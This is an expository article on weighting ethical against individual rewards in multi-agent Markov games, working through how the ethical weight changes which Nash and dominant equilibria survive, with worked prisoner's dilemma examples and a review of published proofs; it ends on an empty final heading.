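# Weighting ethical against self-interested rewards in multi-agent Markov games: which equilibria survive

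## Two rewards, one weight, and the game the agents play

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to collect as much reward as possible. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, usually each with its own reward. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of ethical behaviour in machines, often want such agents to respect a moral value too, such as helping others in need. One way is to multiply a second, ethical reward by a weight and add it to the first. The size of the weight affects which behaviour is in each agent's interest and, because the agents influence one another, which combinations of behaviour are stable. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent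 environments*, set out the definitions that later work on this weight builds on.

### Markov games and their equilibria

A Markov game is the standard model of several agents in a shared environment. In each state, all agents choose an action at the same time, and their joint action determines, possibly with an element of chance, the next state and each agent's reward. For example, suppose two agents gather apples, and one is quicker than the other. The state records where each agent stands, how many apples it holds and which trees bear fruit. The actions are steps in different directions, and when both agents reach for the same apple, the quicker one gets it.

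An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state, and a joint policy consists of one such rule for every agent. The usual measure of a policy is its value, the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow from state s:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …]

E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.8, an apple worth 1 now is worth 0.8 one step later and about 0.51 three steps later. The value of one agent's policy depends on the others' policies, since walking to the nearest tree is worth little if the quicker gatherer is heading there too.

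If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem called a Markov decision process. A policy with the highest value in that problem is a best response to the others. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response, so no agent gains by deviating alone. Dominance is a stronger property because a dominant policy is at least as good for its agent as any other policy, whatever the other agents do.

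A one-step version of the apple example shows how these ideas differ. Suppose a northern tree holds three apples and a southern tree holds two. Each agent can visit one tree, and if both visit the same tree, the quicker agent takes all the apples there. The table lists the quicker agent's apples first.

| | Slower agent goes north | Slower agent goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Quicker agent goes north | 3, 0 | 3, 2 |
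| Quicker agent goes south | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |

Going north is dominant for the quicker agent, who gets three apples instead of two whatever the slower agent does. The slower agent has no dominant policy, because it does better by going the opposite way from the quicker agent. In the only Nash equilibrium, the quicker agent goes north and the slower one goes south.

When every agent has a dominant policy, the combination is a dominant equilibrium, and every dominant equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. But not every Nash equilibrium is dominant, because some agents, like the slower gatherer, have no dominant policy. An agent with a dominant policy can learn it without accounting for the others' policies, while the slower gatherer has to adapt to a rival that may still be learning.

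### The ethical reward

The individual reward, R0, is an agent's self-interested reward before anyone adds an ethical term. In the apple example it might be +1 for each apple and −1 for each step spent hungry. The ethical reward, Re, is the sum of two parts. The normative part, RN, is zero or negative and penalises breaches of a moral requirement. The evaluative part, RE, is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts. If the orchard has a shared box of apples, a designer could penalise an agent for taking from the box when it already has enough, and reward it for putting its surplus in. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use these two rules in their gathering game. They also require that every agent receive the same ethical reward for the same action, and that no action earn both a penalty and a bonus.

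There are two reasons to keep both parts. First, penalties alone would give a perfect score to an agent that breaks no rule but helps nobody, because many good acts are not duties. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the evaluative part for supererogatory acts, which are morally good but not mandatory. Second, an agent pursuing bonuses might learn to disregard the rules. Suppose the penalty for wrongly taking an apple is 1 and the bonus for giving one is 2. Ignoring discounting, an agent that wrongly takes an apple from the box and then gives it back gains 1.

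For this reason Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical, given what the other agents do, only if it maximises the normative value and the evaluative value separately. An agent fails this test if it breaks a rule when it could have kept them all, however many gifts it makes. The test has a limit, though, because the agents' final reward contains only the sum of the two parts. If some policy reaches both maxima at once, then every policy that maximises the sum must also reach both, since neither part can exceed its maximum to make up for a shortfall in the other. If no policy reaches both, then no policy is ethical, and the sum may well be higher for the agent that takes and gives back.

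An agent can have several ethical policies, and some will serve its own interest better than others. A best-ethical policy has the highest individual value among the policies that are ethical given how the other agents behave. When every agent follows such a policy, they are in a best-ethical equilibrium, which is the outcome the designer aims for. Ethical value takes strict priority over individual value, so no gain in apples can justify a loss of ethical value.

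In this formalisation, RN and RE depend only on the state and the agent's own action, while R0 may depend on every agent's action. Other agents can still affect an agent's ethical value, but only by changing the state. For instance, if one gatherer fills the box, the other can no longer earn a bonus by donating. A rule such as "do not reach for an apple at the same moment as someone hungrier" depends on two simultaneous actions, so a designer would have to rephrase it in terms of the state to include it in the ethical reward.

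### From two rewards to one

The designer now picks a positive number w, the ethical weight, and gives each agent the single reward

R0 + w·Re

Combining the two rewards into one gives an ordinary Markov game, called the scalarised game, which has the same states, actions and transitions as the original but different rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use one weight for all agents because they think it would be unfair to offer some agents more than others for ethical behaviour, but they add that their method would also work with different weights.

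A weighted sum has a technical advantage over other ways of combining two rewards. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and a constant factor can move outside the expectation. Writing V0 for the value of the individual reward, Ve for the value of the ethical reward, and Σ for the sum over time steps t, one gets

E[Σ γᵗ·(R0 + w·Re)] = E[Σ γᵗ·R0] + w·E[Σ γᵗ·Re] = V0 + w·Ve

An agent that receives one number per step and maximises its discounted sum therefore also maximises V0 + w·Ve. It can use ordinary single-objective algorithms such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. Convergence proofs for a single learner in a Markov decision process also apply, but they do not automatically extend to several agents learning at once, because each agent is then part of the others' changing environment.

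Most other combinations lack this property. For example, a designer might care about whichever of the two values is lower. Suppose a policy yields an individual total of 2 and an ethical total of 0 when a coin lands heads, and the reverse when it lands tails. Both totals average 1, so the lower average is 1, but the lower total in every run is 0. An agent trained on the lower total of each run would pursue a different goal from the designer's.

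Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, works through a small case that gives a feel for the weight. Two agents walk along a narrow path, and a piece of garbage blocks one of them. If that agent throws the garbage at the other, it reaches its goal quickly, for an individual reward of 10 and an ethical reward of −1. If it carries the garbage to a bin, it arrives later, for an individual reward of 5 and an ethical reward of +1. The bin is the better choice when

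5 + w > 10 − w, that is, when w > 2.5

At w = 1, taking the garbage to the bin scores 6 and throwing it scores 9, so the agent throws it. At w = 3, the scores are 8 and 7, so the agent walks to the bin. This calculation leaves out an ethically neutral option, in which the agent waits until the other has moved away and then pushes the garbage gently aside. If that option earned an individual reward of, say, 8, then 5 + w would have to exceed 8 too, so the weight would have to be above 3. A sufficient weight has to make the ethical act score higher than every alternative, and a neutral alternative can require a higher weight than the most harmful one.

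### Why change the environment and not the learner

The main argument for adjusting the rewards, rather than building agents that put ethics first, is that the designer may not control the agents. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues have in mind environments that third parties will use, with learning algorithms and priorities that the designer does not know. These agents could neglect the ethical reward if they received it separately, so the designer gives them only the weighted sum of the two rewards. They cannot tell the parts apart, and if the weight is right, ethical behaviour earns the most reward.

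Rodríguez Soto traces this approach to two older literatures. In mechanism design, the theorist takes the participants' preferences as given and arranges incentives so that self-interested choices lead to a desired social outcome. Research on social dilemmas, situations in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off, similarly proposes "structural solutions" that change the rules of the situation, usually by adding sanctions or rewards. He adds that a single reward makes the agent's learning problem easier, so even the most basic algorithms are sufficient.

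The argument is sound, but it assumes that the agents take their reward from the environment. That assumption is natural when the designer supplies both the training environment and its rewards, but less so when an agent's owner computes the reward privately, since the owner could leave out the ethical term.

Alternatively, the agents can receive both rewards and rank the two themselves. If they rank lexicographically with the ethical reward first, for example, individual reward only decides between policies with equal ethical value. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this in their gathering game, both agents survived if they ranked the ethical reward first, but only the more efficient agent survived if they ranked their individual reward first.

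Changing the reward is a common approach in machine ethics, but the specific design with a computed weight is less common. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work published before 4 January 2024. They list 22 papers that modify the reward function, more than for any other component of the learning system. They give their total as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another, so the share is between a third and a half. They also list 13 papers that use multi-objective reinforcement learning, which starts with separate rewards for different goals. They observe that the ethical signal is often an extra reward alongside a non-ethical one, such as profit or efficiency. Four of the 13 papers come from one team and use the garbage game described above. According to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, earlier proposals that combined the rewards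 linearly left the designer to tune them by hand, with no guarantee that the result would favour ethical behaviour.

More recent publications treat the computed weight as an established option. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates the single-agent version, in which the designer chooses the smallest weight that guarantees ethical behaviour and can then train the agent with any standard algorithm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) includes the multi-agent version in its survey of related work. Neither reports how many groups have adopted the design.

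A designer who adopts the weighted sum R0 + w·Re has two questions to answer. The first is which joint policies are Nash equilibria of the scalarised game at a given weight, and whether any unethical ones remain among them. The second is whether there is a finite weight at which only ethical policies are dominant, so that an agent does best by behaving ethically even when the others do not. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists for a particular class of games, so how widely their result applies depends on which games belong to that class.

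## How the set of equilibria changes as the weight rises

Raising the ethical weight makes some joint policies stable and others unstable. Each joint policy is a Nash equilibrium over a single unbroken range of weights, which follows by simple algebra from the definitions of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The ranges of different joint policies can overlap, so at some weights the agents may settle on either an ethical or an unethical equilibrium. In some games, a higher weight creates a new unethical equilibrium.

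### The range of weights for one joint policy

Take a joint policy and suppose that one agent considers switching to another policy while the others keep theirs. Let g be the individual value it would gain by switching, and e the ethical value it would lose. Switching does not pay when

w·e ≥ g

For fixed policies, g and e are constant and only w varies. If the agent would lose ethical value by switching (e > 0), the condition holds at every weight from g/e upwards. If it would gain ethical value (e < 0), the condition holds at every weight up to g/e. If its ethical value would stay the same (e = 0), the agent switches whenever it gains individually, whatever the weight.

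The joint policy is an equilibrium at the weights that satisfy this condition for every agent, every possible switch and every starting state. Each condition sets a lower limit on the weight, sets an upper limit or does not depend on the weight, so the weights that satisfy all of them form an interval. This interval may be empty, contain a single weight or have no upper limit. So if a joint policy stops being an equilibrium as the weight rises, it is not an equilibrium at any higher weight.

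Rodríguez Soto's garbage example shows the pattern for one agent. If the agent also has the neutral option of pushing the garbage aside, throwing it is optimal up to w = 2, pushing it aside from 2 to 3, and carrying it to the bin from 3 upwards. With a single agent, policies with different values are optimal over ranges of w that meet only at their endpoints, and the ethical value of the agent's choice never falls as w rises. With several agents, neither has to be true, because each agent's best choice also depends on what the others do.

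### What remains at high weights

A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, while a stochastic policy picks actions at random with set probabilities. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies. For example, an agent with three actions in each of ten states has 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and two such agents have about 3.5 billion deterministic joint policies. Each joint policy contributes at most two endpoints, so the set of deterministic equilibria can change only at finitely many weights, called breakpoints. The set stays the same above the highest breakpoint. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the same finiteness in their proof about dominant policies.

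The deterministic equilibria above the highest breakpoint are those whose range of weights has no upper limit. An upper limit arises whenever some agent could gain ethical value by switching policy, so in these equilibria each agent already has the highest ethical value available, given what the others do. Each agent must also have the highest individual value among the policies with that ethical value, since otherwise it would switch at any weight. Conversely, if a joint policy has both properties, the weight has only lower limits. There are finitely many of them to consider, because an agent facing fixed opponents always has a deterministic best response. The joint policy is therefore an equilibrium at every weight above the largest limit.

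If each agent has a policy that maximises both the penalties part and the bonuses part given what the others do, the surviving deterministic equilibria are exactly the deterministic best-ethical equilibria. Otherwise, the agents' policies in the surviving equilibria maximise only the sum of the two parts, and these equilibria may include one in which the gatherer takes an apple and gives it back.

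A game may also have no deterministic equilibrium at any weight. Suppose two agents play a guessing game with no ethical significance, in which one wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. The ethical weight does not affect this game, and its only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

The argument does not extend to stochastic equilibria. Each stochastic joint policy has its own range of weights too, but because there are infinitely many such policies, there may be no last breakpoint. Suppose two gatherers each have a spare apple and simultaneously choose between two donation boxes, one to the north and one to the south, each with room for one apple. If they choose different boxes, each donates and receives an ethical reward of 1, but if they choose the same box, they block each other and neither donates. Walking north reduces a gatherer's individual reward by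 1, and there is no discounting.

Above w = 1, this game has two deterministic equilibria, in which one gatherer goes north and the other south, and both are best-ethical. But there is a third equilibrium, in which each gatherer goes north with probability

q = 1/2 − 1/(2w)

At w = 10, each gatherer goes north 45% of the time. Going north then leads to a donation with probability 0.55 and going south with probability 0.45, so the ethical policy would be to go north every time. The gatherers still go south more often, because the shorter walk exactly offsets the lower chance of donating. At w = 100, they go north 49.5% of the time and the ethical loss is smaller, but no finite weight eliminates this equilibrium. A designer can therefore count on high weights to remove unethical equilibria only among deterministic joint policies. The exception is when each agent's ethical policy is strictly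 dominant, because then no other equilibrium exists, deterministic or not.

### Two prisoner's dilemmas

The most interesting changes often happen at intermediate weights, and the prisoner's dilemma illustrates them well. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The four payoffs are the temptation (for defecting against a cooperator), the reward (for mutual cooperation), the punishment (for mutual defection) and the sucker's payoff (for cooperating with a defector).

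In game A these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In game B they are 4, 3, 2 and 0, so only the temptation and the punishment differ, each by 1. The designer adds w times an ethical reward, which is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A player's total payoffs are then as follows.

| | Game A: other cooperates | Game A: other defects | Game B: other cooperates | Game B: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + w | w | 3 + w | w |
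| Defect | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Comparing the two rows gives the weights at which each deterministic joint policy is an equilibrium.

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | up to 1 | up to 2 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 1 to 2 | never |
| Both cooperate | 2 and above | 1 and above |

Defection is dominant in both games below w = 1, and cooperation is dominant in both above w = 2. These two thresholds alone do not distinguish the games.

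Between the thresholds, each player in game A does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Against a defector, cooperating earns w, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5, which is more than the 3 + w from cooperating. At w = 1.5, one player therefore cooperates and the other defects, but the game doesn't determine which player does which. The cooperator gets an individual payoff of 0 and the defector gets 5, whereas each got 1 before the designer intervened, so the player that responds to the ethical incentive ends up worse off and the one that ignores it gains.

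Game A also has a stochastic equilibrium in this range. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p + w on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. The two are equal when

p = w − 1

At w = 1.5, each player cooperates half the time and gets an average individual payoff of 2.25. This equilibrium treats the players equally, and the probability of cooperation rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the weight goes from 1 to 2. However, at w = 1.5 each player is exploited a quarter of the time, cooperating while the other defects.

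Players in game B instead want to match each other's actions. At w = 1.5, mutual cooperation gives each a total of 4.5 and mutual defection gives each 2, so both prefer mutual cooperation. But a player who starts cooperating while the other still defects gets only 1.5, so neither will switch first. Cooperating is the better choice if the other player cooperates with a probability above 2 − w. At w = 1.1, a player would have to be more than 90% confident in the other's cooperation, and at w = 1.9 more than 10% confident. When both players cooperate with probability 2 − w, they are in a stochastic equilibrium. They cooperate less often in this equilibrium as the weight rises, because a stronger ethical incentive lowers the level of trust at which a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

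Players' behaviour in game B can also depend on the order in which a designer tries weights. Suppose the players always choose a best response to each other and change only when they strictly gain. If they start out defecting and the designer slowly raises the weight, they keep defecting until it passes 2. If they start out cooperating and the designer slowly lowers the weight, they keep cooperating until it falls below 1. Two training runs at w = 1.5 could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether that weight is sufficient.

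The games differ in how much a player gives up by cooperating. Against a cooperator, the player gives up the temptation minus the reward, which is 2 in game A and 1 in game B. Against a defector, the player gives up the punishment minus the sucker's payoff, which is 1 in game A and 2 in game B. Cooperation becomes the better choice in each situation once the weight is large enough to offset that loss. If the loss is smaller against a defector, as in game A, one player exploits the other at equilibrium in the intermediate range of weights. If it is smaller against a cooperator, as in game B, the players face a coordination problem in that range. If the two losses are equal, the equilibrium changes directly from mutual defection to mutual cooperation as the weight rises.

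Whether a change counts as an improvement then depends on which equilibrium the designer expects. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, study a designer who can add rewards to an existing game but cannot build a new one. They distinguish an optimistic standard, under which the designer judges the changed game by its best equilibrium, from a pessimistic one, under which the designer judges it by its worst. In game B, a weight of 1 is enough for cooperation on the optimistic standard, but the weight must exceed 2 on the pessimistic one. The pessimistic standard seems right for a designer who does not control how the agents learn, which is the situation that motivated the weighted reward.

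A weight can meet even the pessimistic standard while some higher weight fails it. Suppose two agents can each give nothing, a small gift or a large gift, for an ethical reward of 0, 1 or 2. The table shows each agent's individual payoff, with its own choice in the rows.

| | Other gives nothing | Other gives a small gift | Other gives a large gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 0 | 3 | 1 |
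| Give a small gift | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Give a large gift | 0 | −4 | 0 |

At w = 2, giving nothing beats a small gift whatever the other agent does, so neither agent gives a small gift. Once small gifts are ruled out, a large gift is always best, earning 4 compared with 0 or 1. The only equilibrium, deterministic or stochastic, is for both agents to give large gifts, which is also the ethical outcome. At w = 3.5, if one agent gives a small gift, the other earns 3.5 by doing the same and 3 from either alternative. Both giving small gifts is therefore a second equilibrium, although a large gift would be more ethical. This equilibrium exists from w = 3 to w = 4 and does not return at higher weights.

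The payoffs are contrived, but they bear on a published method. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues search for the lowest sufficient weight, assuming that every higher weight is also sufficient. In a finite, fully observed game, this assumption is correct for the ethical joint policy they use as a reference, because a best-ethical equilibrium has only lower limits on the weight and so remains an equilibrium as the weight rises. But agents trained at a sufficient weight will not necessarily learn that joint policy. In the gift game, anyone who accepted w = 2 and inferred that w = 3.5 must also be safe would be wrong.

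### Equilibria for some choice of weights

Game theorists studied weighted payoffs before anyone used them to train ethical agents. *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (Shapley, 1956) considers games whose payoffs are lists of items, such as ships, men and money, with unknown relative values. Shapley called an outcome a strong equilibrium if neither player can, by acting alone, improve one item on its list without worsening another, and a weak equilibrium if neither can improve all the items at once.

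By Shapley's theorem, the strong equilibria are exactly the outcomes that are Nash equilibria when each player adds up its items with some set of strictly positive weights. For weak equilibria, some of a player's weights may be zero, but not all. The easy direction is that every Nash equilibrium of a game with strictly positive weights is strong. If a player could improve one of its items without worsening the others, it could also increase its weighted sum, so the outcome would not be an equilibrium of that game.

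Shapley proved the other direction geometrically. With the opponent's strategy fixed, the payoffs a player can reach form a convex set with flat sides, because the player can mix its strategies. An outcome that the player cannot improve lies on the edge of this set, and a flat surface can touch the set at that point without cutting into it. The slope of the surface gives the weights. Shapley proved the theorem for two-player zero-sum games and noted that a similar result holds for other games. The journal version, *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* (Shapley and Rigby, 1959), adds that finding these equilibria may be extremely tedious but can be worthwhile, because it narrows down the weightings to compare.

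In a Markov game, an agent's choice in one state affects which states it reaches later, so its value is not a linear function of its policy, and Shapley's geometric argument does not apply directly. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) solves this for games with a fixed number of steps. It describes a policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state at each step. Values are linear in these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a set with flat sides, so the geometric argument applies. The paper's Pareto-Nash equilibria, the counterpart of Shapley's strong equilibria, are exactly the Nash equilibria of the games with strictly positive weights. At least one exists in every finite game of this kind.

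The theorem excludes no joint policy in games A and B. Every joint policy in them is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because a player can gain individual reward only by cooperating less and ethical reward only by cooperating more. Which of these equilibria survive therefore depends entirely on the choice of weight. The 2026 paper *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* reaches a similar conclusion for weak equilibria. It describes the weights as a device for selecting among equilibria, since the full set of weak equilibria is a property of the game and does not change with the weights.

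The equilibria also depend on whether the agents share a weight. Shapley allows each player its own weight, as do Lin and colleagues. In game B, one player cooperates and the other defects in equilibrium if the cooperator has a weight of 2.5 and the defector a weight of 0.5. This is impossible with a common weight, because the cooperator needs a weight of at least 2 and the defector a weight of at most 1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose a common weight for fairness, and it also happens to prevent one player from exploiting the other in game B, though not in game A.

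An agent whose individual reward has zero weight maximizes only its ethical reward, so it might follow the rules, donate what it can and still walk in circles. Its policy can be part of an ethical equilibrium. But if walking in circles reduces its individual reward and serves no ethical purpose, the agent will stop once its individual reward has any positive weight. In the reward R0 + w·Re, the individual weight is always 1, so the deterministic equilibria that survive at high values of w are best-ethical and not merely ethical.

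For the multi-agent setting with ethical rewards, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues define the Nash convex hull as the set of all joint policies that are Nash equilibria for at least one choice of weights. It generalises the convex hull used for single agents, which contains every policy that is optimal for some weights. When all agents share the same positive weights, all four deterministic joint policies of game A belong to the set, but only mutual defection and mutual cooperation do in game B.

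Their search for a weight finds only part of this set, because it trains agents at a series of candidate weights and obtains one approximate equilibrium for each. Lin and colleagues point out the same limitation in their own algorithm, which may return only one of several equilibria for the same weights. In game B, the search could find mutual cooperation at w = 1.5 and miss mutual defection, which is also stable.

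Checking that the ethical joint policy is an equilibrium also doesn't show which other equilibria exist. The same gap appears in the reverse problem, where an observer sees agents play an equilibrium and tries to infer their rewards. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) gives an example in which two hunters both hunt stag, in a game where hunting hare together is also an equilibrium. The observation implies only that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. It puts no limit on the payoffs when the other hunter goes for hare. It is therefore consistent with rewards that make stag the dominant choice for both, and also with rewards that create new equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hare.

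Trained agents usually reach only an approximate equilibrium. Lin and colleagues show that if the weights sum to 1 and no agent can gain more than a small amount ε in the weighted game, then no agent can improve all its rewards by more than ε at once. They confirmed this in small games, including a prisoner's dilemma with two objectives. This guarantee gives only modest assurance to a designer who wants ethical behavior, because mutual defection at a low ethical weight also satisfies it.

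Unlike many other ways of combining rewards, weighted sums guarantee that an equilibrium exists. According to *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021), a game may have no Nash equilibrium if players apply a non-linear utility function to their expected payoffs. The paper proves that equilibria exist if the utility functions are continuous and quasiconcave, which roughly means that a player never likes a mixture of two payoffs less than the worse of the two. A weighted sum meets both conditions at any weight.

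### Added rewards that have no effect on the equilibria

Not every added reward can change which joint policies are stable. Reinforcement learning researchers often add rewards to speed up learning, for example by giving an agent credit for getting closer to its goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can backfire if the agent learns to collect the extra credit and neglects the goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this for a single agent. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′ adds the reward

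F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that adding potential-based rewards leaves the Nash equilibria of a multi-agent game unchanged. In the discounted sum of these rewards along any sequence of states, every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The total is always −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the agents do. Every switch therefore has e = 0 in the condition w·e ≥ g, and a larger weight on the added reward makes no difference.

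A designer could create this situation by accident. Suppose the potential is the number of apples in the shared box, and γ = 0.8. A gatherer that puts in an apple receives 0.8 more than it otherwise would at that step, which looks like a bonus for generosity. But the gatherer then receives 0.2 less at every later step while the apple stays in the box. The discounted sum of these deductions is 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.8, which cancels the bonus exactly. If this were the ethical reward, no weight would make the gatherer more inclined to donate.

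Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved a converse in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. If an added reward that depends on the current and next state does not have this form, it may change the equilibria of some game. An ethical reward therefore has to depart from this form to affect stability, but doing so does not guarantee that it changes the equilibria of a particular game.

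Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one agent first chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one. After the risky choice, both agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they differ. Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risk and match in 72% of 100 runs. With potentials that favoured matching, they did so in every run. With potentials that favoured mismatching, they never did. They settled on the safe option, which is an equilibrium of the original game, rather than on mismatching, which is not.

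In another test, Devlin and Kudenko added rewards not based on potentials, including 30 for reaching the mismatched state. Mismatching was now worth 20 in the final stage and matching only 10, and the agents learned to mismatch. The added reward created a new equilibrium, just as an ethical weight does when it makes cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma.

The two kinds of reward could complement each other in a longer game with the same structure as game B. At an intermediate weight, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, suitable potentials might lead learning agents to cooperate without a further increase in the weight. But mutual defection would remain an equilibrium, and agents trained with other methods or from other starting points could still converge to it.

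## When a finite weight makes ethical behaviour dominant

For a single agent that is able to behave ethically, some finite ethical weight is always enough to make ethical behaviour optimal. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proved this in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). With several agents, the weight has to be high enough however the others behave. Such a weight exists if each agent has a policy that is best first ethically and then individually, whatever the others do, and if the others follow deterministic policies. It may not exist if the others act partly at random.

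### The single-agent theorem

The theorem assumes that at least one policy maximises both the penalty part and the bonus part of the ethical value. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare this to the principle that "ought implies can". Given this assumption, there is a positive weight w, shared by the penalties and the bonuses, at which every optimal policy for the reward R0 + w·Re is best-ethical.

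The proof rules out unethical policies one at a time. If an unethical deterministic policy is optimal at some weight, raising the weight eventually gives an ethical policy a higher weighted value, because its total ethical value is higher, and the ethical policy remains better at all larger weights. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a finite weight above which no unethical one is optimal. A single agent always has at least one optimal deterministic policy, which must therefore be ethical above that weight. Ethical policies all have the same ethical value, so an optimal one must also have the highest individual value among them.

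Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues apply the theorem to a fuller version of the garbage example, called the public civility game. The agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches its goal, where it receives 20. It gets an ethical reward of 10 for pushing the garbage into the bin and −10 for throwing it at the other agent. Three policies are each optimal at some weight.

| Policy | Individual value | Penalties | Bonuses | Optimal weights |
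|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | up to 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent, but ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.7 and above |

An agent that ignores the bin instead of using it gains 2.27 − 0.59 = 1.68 in individual value and loses 2.4 in ethical value. The two choices are equally good at an ethical weight of 1.68/2.4 = 0.7, so the weight must be slightly higher to make using the bin better. Throwing the garbage gains 4.08 and loses 12.4, so a weight of only 0.33 is enough to make it worse than using the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 0.71, and an agent trained with Q-learning at that weight took the garbage to the bin.

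### From optimal policies to dominant ones

The last step of the proof relies on a single agent always having an optimal policy. But an agent in a game may not have a dominant policy, so eliminating the unethical candidates might leave none. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) therefore make a stronger assumption about the game.

The paper calls a policy ethically-dominant if it maximises both the penalties part and the bonuses part of the agent's ethical value, whatever the others do. A best-ethically-dominant policy must also have the highest individual value among the policies that are ethical against the others' behaviour, again whatever that behaviour is. If every agent has such a policy, the game is "solvable" and the joint policy is a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. The paper then states three results:

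- Proposition 1: if every agent has an ethically-dominant policy, there is a weight at which every dominant policy of the scalarised game is ethically-dominant.
- Proposition 2: if every agent has a best-ethically-dominant policy, there is a weight at which every dominant policy of the scalarised game is best-ethically-dominant.
- Theorem 1: if the game has a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, there is a weight at which this equilibrium is a dominant equilibrium of the scalarised game.

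The proof of Proposition 1 resembles the single-agent argument. If a policy is dominant at some weight but not ethically-dominant, then for some starting state and some choice of policies by the other agents, it has less ethical value than an ethically-dominant policy. Raising the weight magnifies this shortfall until the policy's total value is also lower there, so it is no longer dominant. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, some weight is high enough to rule out all such policies.

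But a weight that stops unethical policies from being dominant doesn't necessarily make an ethical policy dominant. In game A, the first of the two prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation is best-ethically-dominant because it always earns the ethical reward of 1 and defection never does. Yet between w = 1 and w = 2 neither action is dominant, so the claim that every dominant policy is ethical holds there only because no policy is dominant.

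The published proof of Theorem 1 does not address this difference. It cites Proposition 2 for the claim that best-ethically-dominant policies are dominant at some weight, but Proposition 2 states the converse. The missing argument is in an earlier workshop paper, *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2022). It argues that a best-ethically-dominant policy is best-ethical against any behaviour of the other agents, so a large enough weight makes it a best response to any behaviour. This proves dominance only if a single weight is large enough for all the other agents' policies.

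### The threshold as a ratio of gain to loss

A direct calculation from the published definitions fills the gap and also gives the size of the weight. For an agent with a best-ethically-dominant policy, let N be the individual gain and D the ethical loss from switching to some other policy, given a starting state and the others' policies. By the same condition as for an equilibrium, the switch does not pay if

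w·D ≥ N

D is never negative, because the original policy already has the highest possible ethical value. That leaves two possibilities:

- If D is positive, the switch does not pay at any weight from N/D upwards.
- If D is zero, the alternative has the same total ethical value. Since the original policy maximises the penalties part and the bonuses part separately, the alternative must match it on both. It is therefore ethical too, and the original policy has at least as much individual value by definition. So N is zero or negative, and the switch does not pay at any weight.

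The policy is dominant when no switch pays in any case. The threshold weight is therefore

w* = the largest N/D over all cases in which D is positive

where the cases cover every agent, every alternative policy, every starting state and every combination of the others' policies. With deterministic policies in a finite game, there are finitely many cases, so the largest ratio exists and is finite. The agent's own alternatives can be deterministic without any loss of generality, because an agent facing fixed opponents always has a deterministic best response. If every ratio is zero or negative, any positive weight will do.

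In game A, the ratios are 2/1 against a cooperator and 1/1 against a defector, so w* = 2. In game B the ratios are reversed, so the hardest case is a defecting opponent. A designer who checks only cooperating opponents in game B would choose a weight of 1, which is too low for dominance.

### Whether other equilibria remain

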